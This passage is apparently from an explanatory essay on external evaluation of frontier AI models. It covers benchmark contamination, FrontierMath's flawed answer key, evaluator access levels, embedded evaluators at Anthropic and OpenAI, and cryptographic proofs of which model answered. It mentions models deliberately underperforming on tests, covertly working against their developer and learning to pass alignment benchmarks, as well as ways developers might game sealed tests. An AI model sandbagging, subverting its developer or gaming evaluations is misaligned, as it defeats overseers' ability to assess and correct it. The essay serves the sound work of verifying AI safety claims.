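The two companies discussed another round of testing in 2026, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September. According to a summary by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the proposed agreement would have been legally binding and would have covered only models already on sale, and neither company would have kept the other's data. If that data included transcripts, nobody could have rescored them later.

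*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) repeats a report that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests that lawyers might object because a rival that tests a model learns where its defences fail, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. They might also object because a written warning from a competitor would make a company's legal position much worse if it released the model anyway and something went wrong.

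Rivals can also withdraw access from each other. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access after the 2025 exercise, in a dispute that both companies called unrelated to the exercise, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety problems, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). No second exchange of test results appears to have followed.

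### Public tasks leak and secret tasks need trust

Anyone can repeat a test whose tasks are public, but a developer can also train on them. It may do so by accident, because the answers turn up in text it collects from the web. This is called **contamination**. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the problems and has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. It will score 52%, made up of the 20% it remembers and 40% of the remaining 80%.

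Contamination makes a model look more capable, which a developer may not want on a test of dangerous abilities. But training on a public test of safeguards or behaviour can make a model look safer. A developer could train its model to resist the attacks in the test without making it much better at resisting others.

Anthropic had reported substantial progress on its earlier blackmail tests. In a project published on its Alignment Science Blog in the summer of 2026, researchers used Petri to explore a broad range of new simulated workplaces and still found concerning behaviour in leading models. New scenarios were useful here because rerunning the blackmail tests alone would have missed this behaviour. The result doesn't prove that the models had learned only the old tests, since the new scenarios may have been harder.

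Keeping the tasks secret prevents this kind of training, but readers then have to trust whoever holds the tasks, because they can't judge whether the questions are relevant, the answers are correct, or a developer has seen the material.

### What happened to FrontierMath

Epoch AI created FrontierMath from original, unpublished problems that could take a specialist hours or days to solve. OpenAI paid for much of the work. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the solutions for all but 50 of them. Epoch could not disclose OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission, which it received only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was paying for the work.

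In a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. There is no evidence here that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check, so Epoch set aside 50 problems as a held-out test. If OpenAI's models did much better on the other 250 problems than on these 50, while other companies' models did not, contamination would be the most likely explanation.

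The comparison could detect only a large effect. If a model scored 50% on the 250 problems, its score on the 50 would have to fall to about 30% for Epoch to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference. The 50 problems were also only partly hidden. OpenAI was to receive the questions without the solutions, and it could have asked its mathematicians or models to work out the answers.

Then the answer key turned out to be unreliable. Epoch AI had known of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, and assumed 10% to be conservative. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The new version, released in June, corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. If the 50 held-out problems had errors at the same rate, about 21 were faulty.

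Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the corrected test shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability, as one would expect if the old answer key had marked correct solutions wrong. The same mistake in a secret test of dangerous abilities would make a model look safer than it is. If the problems had been public, someone might have caught the errors sooner. Epoch also could not share OpenAI's test problems without the company's written permission, which may have made outside checking harder.

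OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. But when the corrected version came out, Anthropic's Fable 5 led the rankings, so any advantage OpenAI gained from its access was not enough to put it first.

Epoch AI's newer test has no answer key. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August. A model must prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, in a form that the proof-checking language Lean can verify. Epoch can publish every problem because there is no solution to leak. A search for unknown flaws in real software has the same advantage, since running an exploit shows whether it works. Such a test is much harder to design for biological weapons, because nobody can safely check whether a new plan would work.

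### Who should hold the secret tests?

A secret test loses value with use, because the developer's servers receive every question an evaluator sends through an API. The developer can promise not to store the questions, or, if it provides the model's weights, the evaluator can run the model on hardware where the developer cannot see them.

Another solution is to rotate the tasks. The organisation that holds the test could replace a quarter of them for each new model and publish the retired ones. Outsiders could then rerun the retired tasks and look for errors, while the current ones stayed secret. The replacements might be easier or harder, so the organisation would also need to run an older model on them to keep the scores comparable. This would be expensive, because a test with 385 tasks would need about 96 new ones for every model, each with a checked answer. Retired tasks about weapons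 might be too hazardous to publish, in which case a second trusted organisation could review them privately.

FrontierMath suggests that no developer should own the tasks or decide who else may see them. A group of companies holding the tasks would have a similar problem. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies were planning a safety standards body without government oversight, to launch by early 2027. If such a body also held secret tests, rivalry might stop any one company from seeing the questions early, but all three would still benefit from a test that none was likely to fail.

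A government institute is better placed to keep hazardous material, and an independent research group may be freer to publish unwelcome results. Using both would be safer than using one. If each wrote its own tasks to test the same claim, without sharing them, a leak or a faulty answer key at one would not affect the other's result.

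## When is an outside evaluator independent enough to believe?

An evaluator can write its own secret tasks and still depend on the developer for nearly everything else. METR, for example, takes no payment for its reviews of Anthropic, but it needs the company's models, records and staff, and Anthropic can withdraw all three. Readers therefore learn little from the label "independent" and more from knowing who writes the tasks, who pays for the review and who controls access.

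| Part | What to check |
|---|---|
| Money | Who pays the evaluator, and could the payment depend on the findings? |
| Ownership | Do the evaluator's staff or funders have a stake in the developer, or might the developer buy the evaluator? |
| Staff movement | Have the evaluator's staff worked for the developer, and could they soon take jobs there? |
| Choice of questions | Who decides which risks and which models to examine? |
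| Access | Could the evaluator find evidence that the developer would prefer to hide? |
| Time | Can the evaluator follow up a surprising result? |
| Publication | Can the developer delay, cut or block the report? |
| Being invited back | What does the evaluator lose if the developer dislikes its findings? |

The last part is the hardest to fix, because an evaluator that wants to return has a reason to soften its criticism. In the earlier example, an honest, fully informed reviewer's endorsement lowered the chance of danger from 20% to 5%. If the reviewer withholds a quarter of its objections to stay on good terms with the developer, an endorsement lowers the chance only to about 9%.

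That is still better than the 13% left by the honest reviewer who saw only half the warning signs. The friendly reviewer's endorsement would be worth as little only if that reviewer dropped about half of all objections. Good access can therefore make up for some lack of independence. But the developer grants the access, so the evaluators with the most access also have the most to lose.

### How much can an evaluator conclude from each level of access?

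*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can give an evaluator: use of the model, information about it, and time. It also proposes three levels of access.

At the lowest level, AL1, evaluators have black-box access and minimal information. They send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with its chain of thought. This is enough to prove that a model has a dangerous ability or that its safeguards have a flaw. If the evaluators find nothing, they have little basis for judging whether the model was safe or their search was poor. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.

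AL2 adds a limited view inside the model ("grey-box" access) and substantial information, which can include the developer's own test results and details of its safeguards. For example, evaluators might see the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a particular one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator with only black-box access would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, while one who can read the probabilities needs only one. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL2 for releases with significant jumps in capability.

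AL3 is "white-box" access with comprehensive information. Evaluators can examine the model's internal calculations and train it further. If they suspect that a model is refusing a task or deliberately doing it badly, they can train it on similar tasks and see whether its performance jumps. Failing to find a dangerous ability is then much stronger evidence that the model lacks it, though still not proof. Charnock and colleagues would use AL3 when a model is a step change from earlier ones or when the decision to release it depends on the evaluation.

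Too little time can undo the benefits of access. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, an evaluator can run tests it has already built, but can hardly design new ones or fix those that break. Charnock and colleagues put assessments of more than 20 business days at the long end of the range.

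Developers have some good reasons to limit access. The probabilities that help an evaluator can also reveal a model's size and design, and evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues recommend safeguards from other industries, such as on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and logs of which files an evaluator opens. These safeguards would mostly work, although the logs would also show the developer what the evaluator suspects.

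### The first embedded evaluators

All three levels concern testing a model, which does not show an evaluator whether the company's monitoring works or whether staff follow its rules. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants **embedded evaluators**, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Apollo was trying to become one, so it had an interest in the idea, but its point about timing is correct.

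METR had already tried something less ambitious for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. The first arrangements followed in October and November. The table compares three of them.

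| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models | Whether models covertly work against their developer | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
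| Company's power over the report | No veto, but can require redaction of sensitive information | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redaction of non-public information, and bars results on internal-only models |

### What can Anthropic remove from METR's reports?

Anthropic announced on October 15 that METR would have employee-like access and would publish its results. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six METR employees could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could not veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). However, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company kept the right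 to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

The loss of the veto was a real change. Five days later, METR published a review, conducted under older terms, of Anthropic's August report on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But when a developer can block reviews, readers cannot know from the published reviews alone whether it blocked others.

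It is less clear how narrow the new redaction power is. In the shorter of its two assessments published on November 5, METR stated that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information". That covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns, so it is much broader than a right to protect certain sensitive findings. But METR had started this work in August, so older terms may have applied.

### OpenAI's narrower arrangements

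OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Altman had promised "employee-like access" two months earlier. But Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

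Transluce was unusually open about the details of its arrangement with OpenAI. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. It can ask for more access as it works, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also has to approve each member of the team. Screening for security and conflicts of interest is reasonable, but OpenAI could use the same power to keep out a well-informed critic.

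The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will study at least one. This kind of model was behind most of the activity in the Hugging Face incident. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take complaints there directly. That is a useful check on OpenAI's managers, but the public will have to trust the committee to act.

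The pilot is also, in effect, a trial for a fuller assessment that Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with in early 2027. They have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while its next agreement is still open, though this does not mean that it will soften its findings.

METR's work at OpenAI covers a narrow subject, but METR has more freedom in how it investigates. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plan, under which METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, the stage where a model learns by earning rewards. METR will set its own priorities and can examine snapshots of the model, training transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI chose the run, but its size makes it an obvious place to look. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment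 of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire, by contrast, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might receive another such offer is poorly placed to reassure the public about the bidder. Goodfire's work could still make OpenAI's models safer.

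### How Apollo divided its assessment into claims

Apollo Research will test four claims about whether models covertly work against their developer, which it calls subversion:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

This design makes it easier to see what a reassuring verdict would depend on. The third claim is no stronger than the fourth, because a clean record means little if nobody could have noticed an attempt. The second depends on how hard the testers tried and whether the model recognised the tests. If Apollo confirms three claims but cannot assess the other, readers will know which part of the argument is missing, whereas an overall rating of "low risk" would hide the gap.

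Apollo Research plans two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims, and has promised to include the questions it could not assess. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency". The pilot builds on earlier joint research with OpenAI, some of it on training methods meant to prevent scheming. That experience will help the team, but the team may also have to judge methods it helped test. Apollo also bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on evaluations of that company.

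### Can employees speak freely to an evaluator?

Employees can point an evaluator to things the company's documents don't record. Apollo can talk only to OpenAI staff on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

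OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

Even in an approved conversation, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team reran a failed test until it passed. Apollo can search the logs for the runs or ask OpenAI to attest that they took place. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

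This procedure stops an evaluator from publishing office rumours. An attestation also puts the company's name to a statement, so a false one would be much more damaging than a vague answer in an interview. But OpenAI learns from the request what somebody said, and in a small team it might not be hard to guess who.

Employees had a recent reason to worry, because by mid-October OpenAI had dismissed researchers over alleged disclosures to METR. Writing on behalf of people who support AI whistleblowers, Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings expose the risks of letting companies do so. The opposing view is that this is a matter of confidentiality, since a company may dismiss staff who pass its secrets to outsiders without permission.

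Which account is fairer depends on what the researchers disclosed, whether METR's agreement with OpenAI entitled it to the information, and whether the researchers could have raised the matter another way. OpenAI enforced an ordinary duty if they revealed trade secrets unrelated to safety, but it punished the kind of help evaluators most need if they told an evaluator about a danger the company had kept from it. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees less willing to talk. A written rule on what staff may tell an embedded evaluator, agreed before the work begins, would protect staff and the company better than judging disclosures afterwards.

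### What evaluators ask for

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it works under at OpenAI.

More than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter that goes further, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set out five conditions:

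- Evaluators keep full editorial control. Developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them disclose where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak to the company's board without a filter. Redactions are time-limited and only protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
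- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unwelcome findings, whether through lawsuits or loss of funding.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Transluce's pilot does well against this list on editorial control and access to the board, but falls short on access to the company. OpenAI's right to request redactions of "other non-public information" is also wider than the letter would allow. METR's new position at Anthropic comes closer on access to the company. OpenAI arguably does better on variety, with four organisations to Anthropic's three named evaluators, though Anthropic is in early talks with others.

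One of those three is Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Accenture also helps companies deploy AI, so whether it meets the first condition depends on its other work with Anthropic. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation and admits that pooled or government funding would be better.

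Many of the signatories would benefit if companies took their advice. They include the head of Transluce and staff from METR, SecureBio and FAR.AI, all of which evaluate AI models, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. The letter's protection against retaliation covers evaluators but does not mention the employees who talk to them, a gap that the OpenAI dismissals make more noticeable.

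### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

The harshest critic of METR's role is the blogger SE Gyges, who answers "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The post appeared in September, a month before Anthropic announced its new terms, and makes four main objections.

The first concern is personal ties. METR disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges credits METR for its candour but argues that accountants with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

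Money is another concern. METR refuses cash from AI companies for its evaluations but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges argues is worth millions of dollars. METR is also indirectly linked to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a major funder of nonprofit work on AI whose main donors have invested in the company. Coefficient funded the organisation that METR split off from, and later funded a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was always likely to reach METR but concedes that this is unproven.

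Gyges also doubts that METR, with about 35 employees, could keep track of a company with thousands. Six people with broad access can do more than the two and a half full-time staff METR assigned to its November assessment, but they still cannot watch everything. Their value depends on choosing well what to examine, and on Anthropic not knowing their choices in advance.

The last objection is that METR has no legal authority. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. The October terms do not appear to have changed that. Anthropic gave up its veto, so it cannot suppress a report that METR has written, but this does not guarantee METR the access it needs to write another.

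METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence that it has not become a friendly reviewer. But METR accepted the company's overall conclusion each time, so its willingness to publish a seriously damaging finding is still untested. It has also conceded that the methods it used in its first review would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This would be cheap compared with the evaluations. METR has disclosed social ties only in general terms, which makes them hard for readers to weigh. It could, for example, state how many people on each review had a close relationship with someone at the company, and whether any of those people had control over the conclusions.

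Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make claims about this that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. And when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether it has only learned to do well on that benchmark.

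If Cotra is right, even an evaluator with perfect independence and full access would still be offering an opinion. This strengthens the case for publishing the evidence, so that other experts can judge it themselves. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Her company is among those in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

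### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

A credible finding does little good if the developer ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. It then selected those that identified a specific model or developer and described a possible serious hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.

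| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Collected from the reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Of these, met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of the 179, had a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 25 |

The other 154 findings, or 86%, had no such response. A response counted only if the company announced a specific remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly credited the finding. Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 had some uptake in policy, but only one case led to binding action by a government.

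These figures measure public responses, so they probably understate how often companies act. A developer that fixes a weakness without announcing it counts as having done nothing, and so does one that announces the fix without crediting the evaluator. Secrecy is sometimes sensible, because describing a repaired safeguard can help the next attacker. A company may also have good reason to think a finding was wrong. Neither the study nor the public can distinguish these cases from neglect.

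Developers could easily show how they handled each significant finding by marking it as fixed, disputed, accepted as a remaining risk, or still under investigation. The evaluator could then test any fixes. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI has asked assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. If the delayed report described both the problem and the fix, readers would be better informed than they were about most of the 154 findings.

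## What can cryptographic commitments and secure hardware prove?

An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's servers cannot tell which model is answering, and customers cannot tell whether the model they use is the one in the evaluator's report. Both must trust the developer. Cryptography and secure hardware can replace some of that trust with checks, even if the developer keeps its weights secret.

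### Sealing a plan with a commitment

A **cryptographic commitment** is a short published code that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. It must be *hiding*, so the code reveals nothing about the data, and *binding*, so nobody can feasibly find different data that fits the same code (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*).

Developers can make a commitment with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length. A tiny change to the file produces an unrelated code. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the code for "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop produces a code that begins with ef537f25.

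A developer could seal a test like this:

```
MARCH 1    The developer picks two long random numbers, R1 and R2.
               W = hash(weights, R1)
               C = hash(W, test plan, threshold of 40%, R2)
           It publishes only C.
```

MARCH 10   It runs the test.

JUNE 1     It publishes the result, W, the plan, the threshold and R2.
           Anyone can recompute C and compare it with the March code.
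```

Suppose the model scores 43% and the developer wishes it had set the threshold at 45%. If the developer publishes a plan with a 45% threshold in June, the recomputed code will not match C. To hide the change, the developer would have needed two versions of the plan with the same code, and finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, a 39-digit number.

The random numbers keep the contents hidden. If the developer had hashed only the threshold, anyone could have hashed every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and found the match. Hashing the weights separately lets the developer reveal the plan while keeping the weights secret. An evaluator who has access to the weights and R1 can still check W.

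Commitments could also make system cards easier to follow by showing which results came from the same version of a model. The expert sessions for Mythos 5.1 generally used an earlier snapshot. If Anthropic had printed a commitment to the weights beside each result, readers would have seen two different codes.

### Ways around a sealed plan

A developer can still run the test privately before sealing its plan, just as it can before registering one. It could also seal ten versions of the plan, with thresholds from 30% to 75%, and after the model scores 43%, open only the version with the 45% threshold.

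A public log of all commitments would expose any that the developer never opened, provided the developer cannot file them under another name. The log's operator could include the hash of each entry in the next one. Deleting an old entry would then change every later hash, and anyone who had kept a copy of the log would notice.

An evaluator can make private rehearsals less useful by choosing the questions after the developer commits. For example, the evaluator might hold 2,000 secret questions and wait until C appears in the log. It would then select 200 of them using a public random number that neither side controls, such as the result of a later lottery draw. The developer could still practise on similar questions, but it could not pick a version of the test on which its model happened to score well. The evaluator should also commit to its 2,000 questions in advance, so that it cannot swap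 in harder ones after seeing the model.

The developer could still test one model and sell another, because nothing in the June opening links W to the replies that customers receive.

### Checking which model answered

Even without fraud, customers can get a different model from the one that was tested. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking how trained models are run, gives two examples. Some companies' versions of the open model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on a coarse measure of tool use. Anthropic disclosed a bug in its own service that had gone unnoticed for weeks. The bug prevented the service from choosing the most likely tokens, so Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts.

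A **zero-knowledge proof** shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Here, the statement is that a particular reply came from the weights that match a published commitment. An honest provider can always produce a convincing proof, and a provider without matching weights has practically no chance of producing one.

A checker can verify a huge calculation without repeating it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C. The checker picks a random column of numbers, *r*, multiplies both sides by it, and compares the results.

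```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    claimed C = | 19  22 |    r = | 2 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |                | 43  51 |        | 3 |

A x (B x r)  =  A x | 28 |  =  | 104 |
                    | 38 |     | 236 |

C x r        =  | 104 |
                | 239 |      239 is not 236, so the claim is false.
```

The bottom right number in C should have been 50. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, recomputing C the ordinary way would take a billion multiplications of individual numbers, while this check takes three million. If the checker picks each number in *r* at random from a million possibilities, a wrong answer has at most a one in a million chance of passing. The provider must commit to C before it learns *r*, or it could prepare a wrong answer that passes.

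In this example, the checker sees the matrices, which would include the model's weights. A zero-knowledge system also starts with commitments and random challenges, but it disguises the numbers the checker sees. The provider can work out the challenges by hashing its own earlier commitments, so it cannot choose convenient ones and the two sides do not need to exchange messages.

### How FlashProve works

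On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a research prototype that makes such proofs. The team, which included researchers from MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the cryptography company StarkWare, tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and uses about 17 billion of them for each token.

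Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, describes the process, which runs as follows:

1. The provider commits to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
2. The provider answers a customer's request in the usual way.
3. Afterwards, a GPU goes back over the request and produces a proof that the committed model generated those tokens.
4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment on an ordinary processor, without the weights.

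Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main measurements:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed on one Nvidia H100 GPU | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

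The provider reaches that speed by proving 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. According to Razzaq, a single request runs at only about 17 tokens per second. At that rate, a full-length request would take about a minute.

An earlier system had also proved inference for a model this large, but FlashProve was much faster. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve needs about nine seconds for the same number. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) also described a framework that could support DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, by splitting the calculation into small pieces and merging their proofs.

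*Sable* (2026) describes a fast system whose main proof reveals some values from the model's calculations to whoever checks the proof. That may not matter for a model whose weights anyone can download, but a company with secret weights would need more protection.

Outside evaluators could print the model's commitment in their reports, and customers could then use proofs like these to check that their replies came from the weights the evaluator tested. Constantin lists this kind of check among the uses Anthropic sees for the system. But Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it.

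### What a proof of inference leaves out

The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, which rules out most tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's RNA task gave Mythos 5.1 a million tokens. At FlashProve's current speed, one GPU could prove that many in about two and a half hours, so the amount of computing is manageable. But FlashProve cannot yet handle long sessions, in which each token depends on thousands of earlier ones and takes more work to prove. Some developers report progress on longer sessions. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the startup Attestable announced a limit of 16,000 tokens in August 2026 but labelled its benchmarks as alpha results.

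A useful proof also has to cover decoding, the step in which software picks the next token. The model only supplies a probability for each possible token, and the software often picks one at random, so the right model could have produced almost any reply, including one that came from a cheaper model. The proof therefore has to fix the random numbers and the rule for using them, as well as the weights. The bug that put Thai characters into Claude's replies affected decoding, so a proof covering only the probabilities would not have detected it.

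A commitment to the weights also does not cover safeguards that run outside the model. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so they could share a commitment even though one is much easier to misuse. To show that customers get the safeguards that evaluators tested, the provider would also have to commit to the safeguard software and prove that it ran.

The mathematics behind a proof can be sound while the program that checks it is faulty. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove the main security properties of its protocol. The team also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean, which agreed with the faster checker in regular use on every test proof. But according to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

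This is a realistic worry. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) found a critical flaw in a library for OpenVM, a different proof system. The library accepted a value from the prover without checking it properly, so a dishonest prover could make false equations of one kind appear true. OpenVM's developers have fixed the flaw, which did not affect the proof system itself.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a follow-up aimed at commercial services, labels every technical claim by how well it is supported, for example as a machine-checked proof, a measurement, an assumption or an open question. System cards would be easier to judge if developers labelled their safety claims the same way.

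### How spot checks cut the cost

Proving that every reply came from the promised model would multiply a provider's GPU costs by more than 70, but checking a small random sample can catch a provider that often substitutes a cheaper one. If 5% of replies come from a cheaper model and customers demand proofs for 60 replies chosen at random, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one substituted reply.

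```
Chance that all 60 came from the right model  = 0.95^60     =  4.6%
Chance of catching at least one substitute    = 1 - 0.95^60 = 95.4%
```

If the provider served a million replies, proving 60 of them would use as much GPU time as generating about 4,300 ordinary replies, adding 0.4% to its computing. Catching a substitution rate of 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 checks, and catching a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000.

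The provider must not know which replies customers will check until after it has sent them. If it could recognise an evaluator's account, it could use the right model for the evaluator and a cheaper one for everyone else. The checks therefore have to use real customers' requests, or test requests that look the same. Customers also have to treat a missing proof as a failed one, since a provider that used the wrong model would rather claim a technical fault than admit it.

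Spot checks are poor protection against a rare, targeted substitution. A provider that used a different model for only one customer in 100,000 would probably pass thousands of random checks.

*TOPLOC* describes a less resource-intensive method for people who hold the weights. It stores a compact fingerprint of the numbers inside the model as the model writes. In the paper's tests, the method detected every unauthorised change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. A fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 KB for a reply of 1,024 tokens, compared with almost 19 MB for a FlashProve proof. But the checker has to run the model to compare fingerprints, so the method would suit an embedded evaluator or a government institute with access to the weights, but not the public.

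### Running the test inside secure hardware

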